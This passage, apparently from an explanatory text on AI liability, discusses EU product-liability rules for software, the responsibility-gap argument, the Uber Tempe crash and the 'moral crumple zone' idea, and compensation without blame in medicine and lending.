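These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment delayed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Cars are mostly outside these provisions because the EU approves vehicle types under separate legislation. Until the duties take effect, a rejected applicant in Europe relies mainly on the data-protection rights that the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases clarified.

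The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A manufacturer must pay for injury or death caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. It can also be liable for a fault introduced by an update or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

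Under the directive, a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the maker of mammogram-reading software has disclosed how often the software misses cancers, one missed cancer probably doesn't make it defective, although an unnoticed drop in sensitivity might. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly denied a mortgage can't claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

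### Can responsibility disappear?

With so many parties involved, some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for a machine's error. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Applied to a maker, a deployer and a supervisor, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an error only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The maker cannot foresee what a system that learns from data will do in each case.
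3. The deployer cannot see how the system works.
4. The supervisor has too little time or information to catch the error.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The second premise is true of individual cases, but a maker can be responsible for a kind of error without having predicted the particular instance. No engineer at Uber could have foreseen that a particular woman would cross a road in Tempe that evening, but anyone could have foreseen that some pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, and Uber's software made no allowance for it. A company that knows its mammogram reader misses a fifth of cancers can't name the women whose cancers it will miss, but it can decide whether that rate is acceptable and tell hospitals about it.

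The third and fourth premises often describe the results of choices. A hospital that cannot see inside its software can still test it on its own patients. Whoever designed a job that gives a supervisor one second to respond had much longer to consider that limit. Lack of control at the moment of the error therefore tends to shift responsibility to an earlier decision that someone did control.

In practice, blame may fall on the wrong person rather than on no one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but Uber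 had removed safeguards that might have made up for her inattention.

A legal reply to the argument is that compensation doesn't require blame. The EU directive and the British insurance rule both allow an injured person to be compensated without a finding of carelessness. John Danaher has objected that this doesn't address the desire, common among people who suffer a serious wrong, for someone to deserve punishment for it. Sometimes nobody deserves punishment. If a hospital tested its software and a radiologist read the image competently, but the software and the radiologist both missed a faint tumour, the woman has suffered a bad result even though nobody made a bad decision. She may still deserve compensation, and Sweden's patient insurance can pay for avoidable injuries without proof that anyone was negligent.

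Neither reply helps much in lending. A rejected applicant who would have repaid has no injury that product law recognises and usually no evidence that the denial was wrong. A lender could look for such people by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, as the South African lender did, but neither the bank regulators' guidance nor Fannie Mae's contract requires this.
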